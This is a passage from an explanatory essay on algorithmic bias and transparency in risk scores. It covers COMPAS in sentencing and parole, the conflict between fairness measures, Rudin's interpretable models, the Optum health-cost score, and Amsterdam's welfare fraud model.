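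- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin has not completed a study of its accuracy there, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
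- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These warnings tell a judge that a score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. The limits are also hard to enforce. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the supreme court accepted this. A defendant has little chance of disproving such a statement.

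Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked but got few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe.

When Loomis appealed to the US Supreme Court, Wisconsin defended the ruling in its *Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017). The state described the question as whether a judge may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place.

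### A wrong answer in a New York prison

Glenn Rodríguez's experience suggests that it is difficult for a person who finds a wrong answer to do something about it, as Bradley assumed they could. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York City, tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez had spent 26 years in prison for his part, at age 16, in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

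Rodríguez discovered that the staff member who completed his questionnaire had answered "yes" to question 19, on whether he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues. The answer was wrong, but without the formula he could not calculate its effect on his score. So he compared his report with those of other prisoners. One man's answers were the same as his except on question 19. When another prisoner got a new assessment with only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no", that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1.

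This was good evidence that the error mattered. But Rodríguez could gather it only because he had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds who would show him their reports. It was also indirect, since the same answer may affect the score differently for someone whose other answers are different.

In September 2016 a prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change before his next hearing. But he got no new assessment, even after he filed a formal complaint. In January 2017 he went before the board with the same high score, and this time the board granted him parole.

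Publishing the formula would have let Rodríguez show the effect of the error in minutes, but it would not have made the prison correct the error. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* likewise reports that people had received wrong COMPAS scores because of incorrect data and had no way to correct them after a decision. Question 19 also asks for the evaluator's opinion. Rodríguez noticed that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had answered "no" to it.

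### Trade secrets in criminal courts

Companies also claim trade secrecy to withhold other kinds of software from defendants. According to Wexler, such claims became frequent in the 1990s, when makers of DNA testing kits refused to disclose details of their methods, and most courts eventually sided with them. By 2017 courts in at least ten states had also sided with makers of DNA analysis software. Defendants normally have to show that evidence is likely to be relevant before they can see it. If the evidence is privileged, they often have to persuade a judge that it could be necessary to their case, which is hard to do without having seen it.

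Michael Robinson, who faced the death penalty in Pennsylvania, asked to examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had matched his DNA to a bandanna found near the crime scene. The judge refused, partly because the developer said competitors could copy the code and put him out of business. The jury acquitted Robinson.

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their products, but courts can protect them without keeping the code from the defence. TrueAllele's main rival, STRmix, lets defendants examine its code under a protective order, which forbids them to pass it on, and still claims 54% of the American market. Access can also expose problems. When a federal judge ordered New York City to show one defendant the code of its own DNA program, expert witnesses found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

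A protective order would have let Loomis's expert test how gender and past arrests affected his score. It would do less for a prisoner like Rodríguez, who had no expert and had to write to lawyers from his cell. (The EU's highest court has since considered a similar conflict over a credit score.)

### Different errors for black and white defendants

In May 2016, while Loomis's case was before the court, ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an analysis that did not need the formula. Its journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched the pretrial scores to later criminal records. They calculated error rates for 7,214 people, treating a score of 5 or more as higher-risk. They counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Among people who reoffended, the false negative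 rate is the share who had low scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Higher-risk score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

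Northpointe replied in July 2016 that its scores were about equally accurate for black and white defendants. It argued that a judge who sees a higher-risk score needs to know how likely people with such scores are to reoffend, and that this likelihood, the positive predictive value (PPV), was similar for both groups. ProPublica's own table supports the similarity in PPV, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which error measure matters.

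ProPublica's data had flaws, but correcting them doesn't remove the gap in error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had included too many people who reoffended, because it applied its two-year cutoff properly only to those who didn't. Correcting this lowers the overall share who reoffended from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it lowers the PPV. If those two rates stay the same, the PPV for all defendants falls from 61% to about 52%, which means that nearly half of the people with higher-risk scores did not reoffend.

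### Why equal PPV and equal error rates conflict

A calculation shows why Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right. In a group of N people, a share p, the base rate, reoffends. FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate.

The number of people correctly flagged is (1 − FNR) × p × N. The number wrongly flagged is FPR × (1 − p) × N. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV people wrongly flagged for every person correctly flagged. Therefore:

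FPR × (1 − p) × N = (1 − FNR) × p × N × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × N gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in response to the dispute. It implies that if two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This holds for any method of flagging people, including a judge's intuition.

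Suppose that half of the 1,000 people in group A reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 people in group B. The table shows two ways to score group B:

| | Group A | Group B with A's PPV | Group B with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 | 320 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 27% |

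If PPV (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. If the false positive and false negative rates are the same instead, 60% of flagged people reoffend in group A but only 27% in group B. If PPV is 60% and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups, the score misses 40% of the people who reoffend in group B and 85% in group A.

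All three measures can be equal across groups if the base rates are equal, or if the score's flags are all correct or all wrong. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for scores that give probabilities. Such scores can be calibrated in each group and also have the same average across groups for people with the same outcome only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

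If black defendants in Broward County had had the same error rates as white defendants, their PPV would have been about 70% at their recorded base rate of 51%, compared with 59% for white defendants. A county could try to equalize the error rates by setting a higher threshold for black defendants, but two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race.

### What the formula would have settled

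Publishing the formula would have shown how COMPAS used Loomis's gender and whether question 19 could move Rodríguez's score from low to high. It would also have shown whether Loomis's judge, who treated Loomis's record and risk assessment as separate reasons, had counted the same facts twice. Bradley, citing the company's guide, wrote that the scores depend largely on criminal history, but Rudin concluded that COMPAS does not seem to depend heavily on it.

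The formula would also have shown whether COMPAS uses race. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores and found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants with similar records to get a higher-risk score. Rudin objects that the regression only approximates COMPAS and may not use the same features. COMPAS may ignore race but use age and criminal history, which correlate with race, in a way that a simple regression can't reproduce. Her objection weakens any claim that race is an input, but it doesn't affect the error rates, which ProPublica calculated by counting scores and outcomes.

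But a court cannot work out from a formula which errors to equalise, because the choice depends on how much harm each error does and who should bear it. A person who would not reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge interpreting a higher-risk score has good reason to care about PPV.

A formula also cannot establish the true base rates, because the data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded difference is larger than the real one.

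ProPublica also found that 61.2% of men rated high-risk in Broward County reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. The county did not use Northpointe's separate test for women. This supports Bradley's view that ignoring gender can make scores less accurate, but whether a court may judge someone partly by their sex is a legal and moral question.

### Rudin's case for transparent models

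Rudin's answer to such secrecy is to avoid opaque models in high-stakes decisions wherever a transparent one works as well. She illustrates this with CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises the following quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if this reduces errors by at least one percentage point. From the Broward data it produced this model:

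- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list has about the same false positive and false negative rates as COMPAS on that data. It is also much less vulnerable to clerical mistakes, because COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If staff get each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

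Another of her examples adds up points for age and past arrests. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests gets one point for his age and one for his arrests, and a total of 2 corresponds to a 73% risk of arrest within three years. If one of those arrests is a mistake in the records, he can work out that his total should be 1 and his risk 50%. Rodríguez had to search other men's reports for this kind of information.

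Rudin rejects post-hoc explanations as a substitute for transparent models. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would itself be a transparent model and could replace the opaque one. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and a person may not know whether their case is one of them. Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may include features that the model doesn't use. Rudin thinks this happened with ProPublica's regression, which indicated that COMPAS used race.

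She also argues that judges can't sensibly combine an opaque score with other facts. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, but a judge who doesn't know this can't tell whether to consider it separately.

She thinks companies keep selling opaque models because they can charge for them, whereas few people would pay for a model made of three rules. She therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of transparent alternatives.

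### Laypeople and simple models

Other researchers have found COMPAS easy to match. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model with just four features (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) did as well as COMPAS. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave 400 online workers short descriptions of defendants from ProPublica's data, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. Each worker judged 50 of the 1,000 defendants, so each defendant received 20 judgments.

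The workers were right about 62% of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid took the majority answer for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same people. A simple linear model with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS. The workers' errors differed by race in the same direction as those of COMPAS, although the workers were not shown the defendants' race.

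This does not mean untrained people can generally replace a risk score. The workers learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that, without this feedback, people did worse than COMPAS. The two-feature model is better evidence for Rudin's position because it doesn't depend on how the workers received their information.

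All these results are also modest. In ProPublica's data, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time.

### Many good models and different people

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains why a simple model can often match a complex one. When an outcome depends heavily on chance, as a future arrest does, even the best model makes many errors, and many different models are nearly as accurate. Some of these are likely to be simple. Researchers call a set of nearly equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing.

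Their main example is a dataset of loan applicants from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Seven kinds of model, including a neural network, had accuracies from 69.7% to 73.8%, and a transparent model scored highest. A decision tree with only seven end points reached about 72%.

A defendant's prediction can depend on which of many similarly accurate models is used. In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) found every short rule list whose performance on the COMPAS data was within a chosen margin of the best one. One list within one percentage point of the best accuracy gave a different prediction from the best list for 11% of people. For 29% of people, at least one list within that margin contradicted the best list's prediction.

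Two of their lists show how this happens. One is 62.5% accurate and predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences and no juvenile misdemeanours. The other is 60.9% accurate and predicts reoffending only for men with a juvenile record and for people aged 18 to 20 with no priors. The first list predicts that a 30-year-old man with four priors and no juvenile record will reoffend, while the second predicts that he won't. The two lists disagree about 32.5% of the people in the data.

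So comparing overall accuracy can miss a large change in who gets which result. If a court replaced COMPAS with Rudin's rule list, the error rates might stay the same while many defendants moved between low and high risk. A defendant rated high-risk could see exactly which rule applied to him, but could also object that another rule list that is almost as accurate would have rated him low-risk.

Rudin and colleagues see this variety as an opportunity, because an agency can choose a model that is both accurate and fairer. In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) found rule sets for the COMPAS data that had accuracies from 56% to 65% but differed widely in how evenly they distributed predictions by race and gender. However, the identity still applies to every model, so a better choice can reduce some disparities but can't make PPV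 and both error rates equal across groups while base rates differ.

Accuracy is a stronger objection to Rudin's position in some fields than in others. She argues mainly from tabular data with meaningful features, such as age and past arrests. She accepts that deep learning brings major gains with images, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models too. The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model can vary even between similar datasets. In the pneumonia project, for example, the neural network clearly beat logistic regression on one set of records but only narrowly on the other, where a GA2M later matched it.

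Transparent models can also take more computing time and expertise to build. But Rudin's weaker proposal largely answers these objections, because it would require a test for each task before anyone decides whether the opaque model is worth using.

### COMPAS and similar tools since Loomis

New York's parole board was still using a version of COMPAS, called COMPAS Re-entry, in May 2023, after these criticisms. The law professor Martha Rayner criticised its secrecy in a *Times Union* article, which Fordham Law News (2023) summarised. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* cites a 2023 Vera Institute of Justice report on 168 hearing transcripts, which found that most people denied parole had low COMPAS scores.

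The United States has no national register of risk assessment tools, so it is hard to say how widely courts and prisons use COMPAS in 2025 and 2026. Some alternatives are more open about their scoring. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, has nine factors with published weights, and the federal prison system has published the points behind its risk tool, PATTERN. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban may not cover a score that also uses a verified criminal record, as COMPAS does.

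## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

Arrests are only a rough measure of crime, so a model can predict them well and still mislead a judge. American hospitals had a similar problem with a score meant to identify the patients who most needed extra care. Its developer, Optum, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

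Hospitals and insurers use the score to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so they admit only a few patients. According to slides published by SCAN Health Plan, the software scores 70 million American patients a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in *Science* in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined the score at a large academic hospital. They used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling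 them.

### Equal scores, unequal health

As the COMPAS dispute showed, a score usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Obermeyer and colleagues chose a measure that fitted the purpose of the programme, which was that patients with the same score should be equally sick whatever their race:

E[Y | R, black] = E[Y | R, white]

R is the score and Y is an outcome, here the number of active chronic conditions. The left side is the average outcome among black patients with a given score, and the right side is the average among white patients with the same score.

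At the 97th percentile of the score, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions ignores how severe they are, so the researchers also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier studies, the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

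To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% shows how large the gap was, but a better model would not necessarily select that many black patients. The swaps relied on illnesses from the year the score was supposed to predict, and that information would not be available to any model in advance. They also only replaced white patients with black ones, even if another white patient below the threshold was sicker than the black patient chosen.

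The score selected fewer Black patients than their health warranted, but a simpler audit that compared only selection rates could have missed this. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the threshold, so an auditor might have concluded that the score favoured them. Their share above the threshold should have been even higher because more of them were very sick.

### How an accurate prediction became unfair

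Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause because they had the model's inputs and knew its target, which outside researchers rarely do. The bias arose in four steps:

1. The developer left race out of the inputs. The model used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and the previous year's costs.
2. The target was the patient's total medical costs in the following year, and the model predicted these about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.
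3. Hospitals and insurers spent less on black patients who were equally ill. For the same number of chronic conditions, a black patient cost $1,801 less per year. For the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144.
4. A black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost.

The study cites several likely reasons why spending differed, but it does not establish the cause. Poorer patients can find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, even if they are insured. Some black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat black patients differently. In a randomised trial in Oakland, black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was black. Black patients at the hospital had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

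The two sides of the equation are almost equal when Y stands for cost, which makes the model look fair, but not when Y stands for illness. An audit that compared the model's predictions only with cost, the target it was trained to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

The mistake was to treat costs as a measure of illness, which could produce this bias even if the cost data were accurate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (2025) attributes unintended bias to the underlying data, which is only partly true here.

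### A correct explanation for two patients

An invented example shows why explaining the prediction would not have been enough. Suppose the model is a formula that anyone can read:

predicted cost = $1,000 + $800 × number of chronic conditions + 0.4 × last year's cost

The hospital enrols everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. Ann and Beth have the same four illnesses, but Beth couldn't get time off work to see a specialist, so her care cost less.

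| | Ann (white) | Beth (black) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Last year's cost | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Predicted cost | $8,200 | $7,400 |
| Actual cost the next year | $8,200 | $7,400 |
| Enrolled | Yes | No |

If Beth asks why she didn't get a place, the hospital can tell her that her predicted cost was $800 lower than Ann's because her care cost $2,000 less last year. This explanation is complete and matches the model exactly. It doesn't mention race, and it makes sense because past spending is a good guide to future spending. The hospital could add that Beth would have qualified if her care had cost $1,500 more.

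Someone who compares the two patients may notice that they are equally ill, but a cost model can correctly predict different costs for equally ill people, and two patients can't reveal a pattern by race. If Beth had a fifth illness and the same costs last year, she would have Ann's score while being sicker than Ann. Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern across thousands of patients, and could see it only by comparing the scores with diagnoses, blood pressure and blood tests. Even these records may understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor.

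Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, similarly argues that most technical methods of explanation show a rejected job applicant which features of her CV lowered her score, but leave out the choices behind the model, such as how its designers defined a successful employee. A different definition might have got her the job.

### What happened when the target changed

To test the effect of the prediction target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and excluding race each time. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The researchers then applied each model to patients who were not in the training data and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

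| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first three columns of figures show these patients' share of each total. Changing the target shifted those shares by at most 4.4 percentage points, but it nearly doubled the proportion of these patients who were black.

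The table also weakens the best defence of using total costs, which is that the programmes are partly meant to save money. They save it mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on avoidable costs was better at finding patients who would have those costs. So even a hospital that cared only about savings would have had a reason to change the target, and doing so would have led it to select more black patients.

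After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change on existing data. In the 2019 paper, adding the improvements to a later version of the product was still a goal.

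A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, in this case for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. The hospital assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. If some of them are too ill for extra appointments to make much difference, even a perfect prediction of illness would send some of the help to the wrong people. To find out who benefits, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, which is the kind of evidence the pneumonia records lacked.

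### Rules that people understand but can't justify

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), published the year before the *Science* study, explains why a clear description of a rule may not justify it. It distinguishes inscrutable models, which are opaque because of their complexity, from nonintuitive models, which may be easy to follow but whose rules work for reasons nobody can sensibly explain. For example, one study found that employees who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. Anyone can understand that rule, but it is hard to say why it holds or whether an employer should use it.

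Making a model readable shows what its rules are, but not whether they are justified. Selbst and Barocas argue that people who call for explanations usually rely on intuition to judge that. Intuition was enough to question the pneumonia model's asthma pattern, but if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known whether the pattern was an error or a discovery.

They also criticise explanations that tell people how to get a different result, such as the advice that Beth should have spent $1,500 more. Such explanations can be useful, but they leave the rule unquestioned and make the person responsible for adapting to it.

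Whether a rule is intuitive does not determine whether it is justified. The cost score was intuitive but unjustified. Sick people usually cost more, so an expert who read the formula would probably have approved it. Selbst and Barocas warn that intuition can lead people to accept false patterns that fit their beliefs. The pattern in the cost score was true, which made the mistake even harder to see.

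### Documenting the choices

Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document why they built a model as they did. The record should cover the aims and constraints they started with, how these shaped the model, and how people use its results. One version of the proposal follows the environmental impact statements that American agencies have prepared since the 1970s. Developers would have to state the target, the data and the features, list the options they rejected and explain why, and predict the effects of each option, including not building the model. The public could comment on a draft. Companies that don't want to reveal their strategy could keep the document private until a regulator or a court asks for it.

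They illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and refuses black applicants more often. When asked why the data matter, the engineer can only say that they predict default. But her records might show that the team tested the model without the data and found a wider racial gap. That would give the court relevant evidence that the model's formula could not provide, though it would not settle whether the model is acceptable.

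In such a document, the developer would have had to name total cost as the score's target and explain why it preferred this to avoidable costs or a measure of health. A hospital could then have asked whether that target suited a programme for sick people.

One objection is that developers would be writing the evidence about themselves. They could omit an alternative that made the product look bad, or invent respectable reasons afterwards. Selbst and Barocas offer a partial answer, which is that the other side in a lawsuit can demand internal documents and question the engineers under oath. That makes lying riskier, but it only helps people who can afford to sue.

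Accurate documentation can also be incomplete, and court procedures can't fix that. There were good reasons to predict cost. Insurers already hold detailed cost records, and the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A developer could have truthfully recorded all this without considering race. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain impossible to judge even when they are documented.

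The better safeguard against such omissions is to make the document state something that outsiders can test, such as that patients with the same score are about equally ill in every racial group. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this without contacting the developer until they had finished. They could have found the difference in illness between racial groups from the scores and medical records alone, but they would have had to guess at its cause if they hadn't also known what the score was trained to predict.

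In 2020 Milliman, which sells another risk score, ran the same kind of test on its own product, using metrics similar to those in the *Science* study. Its model leaves out past costs, so low past spending would not lower the score of someone like Beth. Leaving out past costs would not remove every source of bias if the target were still cost, since the model would give more weight to illnesses on which insurers spend more. A company that tests its own product has an interest in a good result, so the test is more convincing if independent researchers can repeat it.

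### Optum's reply and the regulators' response

Optum confirmed the researchers' numbers but called their conclusions misleading. In a statement reported by Healthcare Finance News, it welcomed the finding that the model was "highly predictive of cost" but argued that the score was only one of many things hospitals were meant to consider. It said the most important was "the doctor's expertise", in a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

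The hospital's records give this defence little support. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. The difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the black share to 26.9%. These simulated figures ignore some practical limits on whom doctors could enrol, but they provide no evidence that doctors corrected much of the bias.

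On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the head of UnitedHealth. They told the company to stop using the algorithm or show that it was not discriminatory, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the regulators' view that the results were unlawful "whether intentional or not".

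In a July 2024 memo, New York's financial regulator told insurers to test AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination before using them, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. An insurer that finds that a system affects one group disproportionately must look for a less biased alternative. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they compared targets, but the memo covers decisions about whom to insure and at what price, not a hospital's choice of patients for extra care.

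## Welfare fraud scores opened to inspection in Amsterdam and France

Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to record their choices so that outsiders could question them. Amsterdam went further and gave journalists several versions of a model it had built to screen welfare applications, and data on the model's performance. France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, published the code of its risk score in January 2026, after refusing for more than three years to release the version in use. Both models are simple enough for an outsider to work through.

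Amsterdam was reacting partly to events in Rotterdam, which scored its welfare recipients for possible fraud between 2017 and 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and WIRED magazine used freedom of information law to get the code, the training data and the finished model. They found the model biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Rotterdam had never tested for such bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

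### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can delay money that the applicant badly needs, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of them, and save €2.4 million a year.

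The model was an explainable boosting machine, the readable type that adds up a curve for each feature. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, which Lighthouse Reports considers a weakness. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of foreign applicants, the model could learn the same bias, and inspectors could not tell from its curves that the labels were wrong.

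The city asked several bodies for advice. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Criticism from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them, led the city to use fewer features and drop age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that running an algorithm on every application was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

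Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, also objected. He warned that correcting the model's bias against migrants as a whole could leave a hard-to-detect bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the live pilot was due to start.

### Choosing which errors to equalise

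The city decided that the burden of wrongful investigation should fall evenly on different groups. It measured this by the false positive share, the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
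| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (one minus PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last one suggests the opposite, as in the dispute over COMPAS. The city rejected the last measure because it thought that measure reflected the efficiency of the predictions more than the harm to vulnerable groups.

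The measure it chose has a drawback too:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The figures in the table imply that 47% of applications from Dutch applicants and 60% of those from non-Dutch applicants really needed investigation (the base rate). If the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have been 13.7 / 40.3, or 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have faced a higher risk of being flagged than Dutch applicants in the same position, even though the result would have been fair by the city's measure.

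The problem almost disappears if few applications need investigation. With base rates of 5% and 8%, equal false positive shares would make the two false positive rates differ by only about 3%. So the choice between these two measures mattered more in the city's test data than it probably would among ordinary applicants.

### Before and after reweighting

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to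 wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the bias by nationality, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. In an invented example of how this can work, 40 of 100 Western applicants in the training data carry the label "investigation worthy", compared with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants. If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 50. The analysts multiply each Western "worthy" case by 50/40 = 1.25 and each non-Western one by 50/60 = 0.83, and swap the two weights for cases without the label. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so features that stand in for nationality help less in predicting it.

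After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share in tests. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms gives April to July.) The groups more likely to be wrongly flagged changed again:

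| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more applicants than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at its main task, finding applications that deserved investigation.

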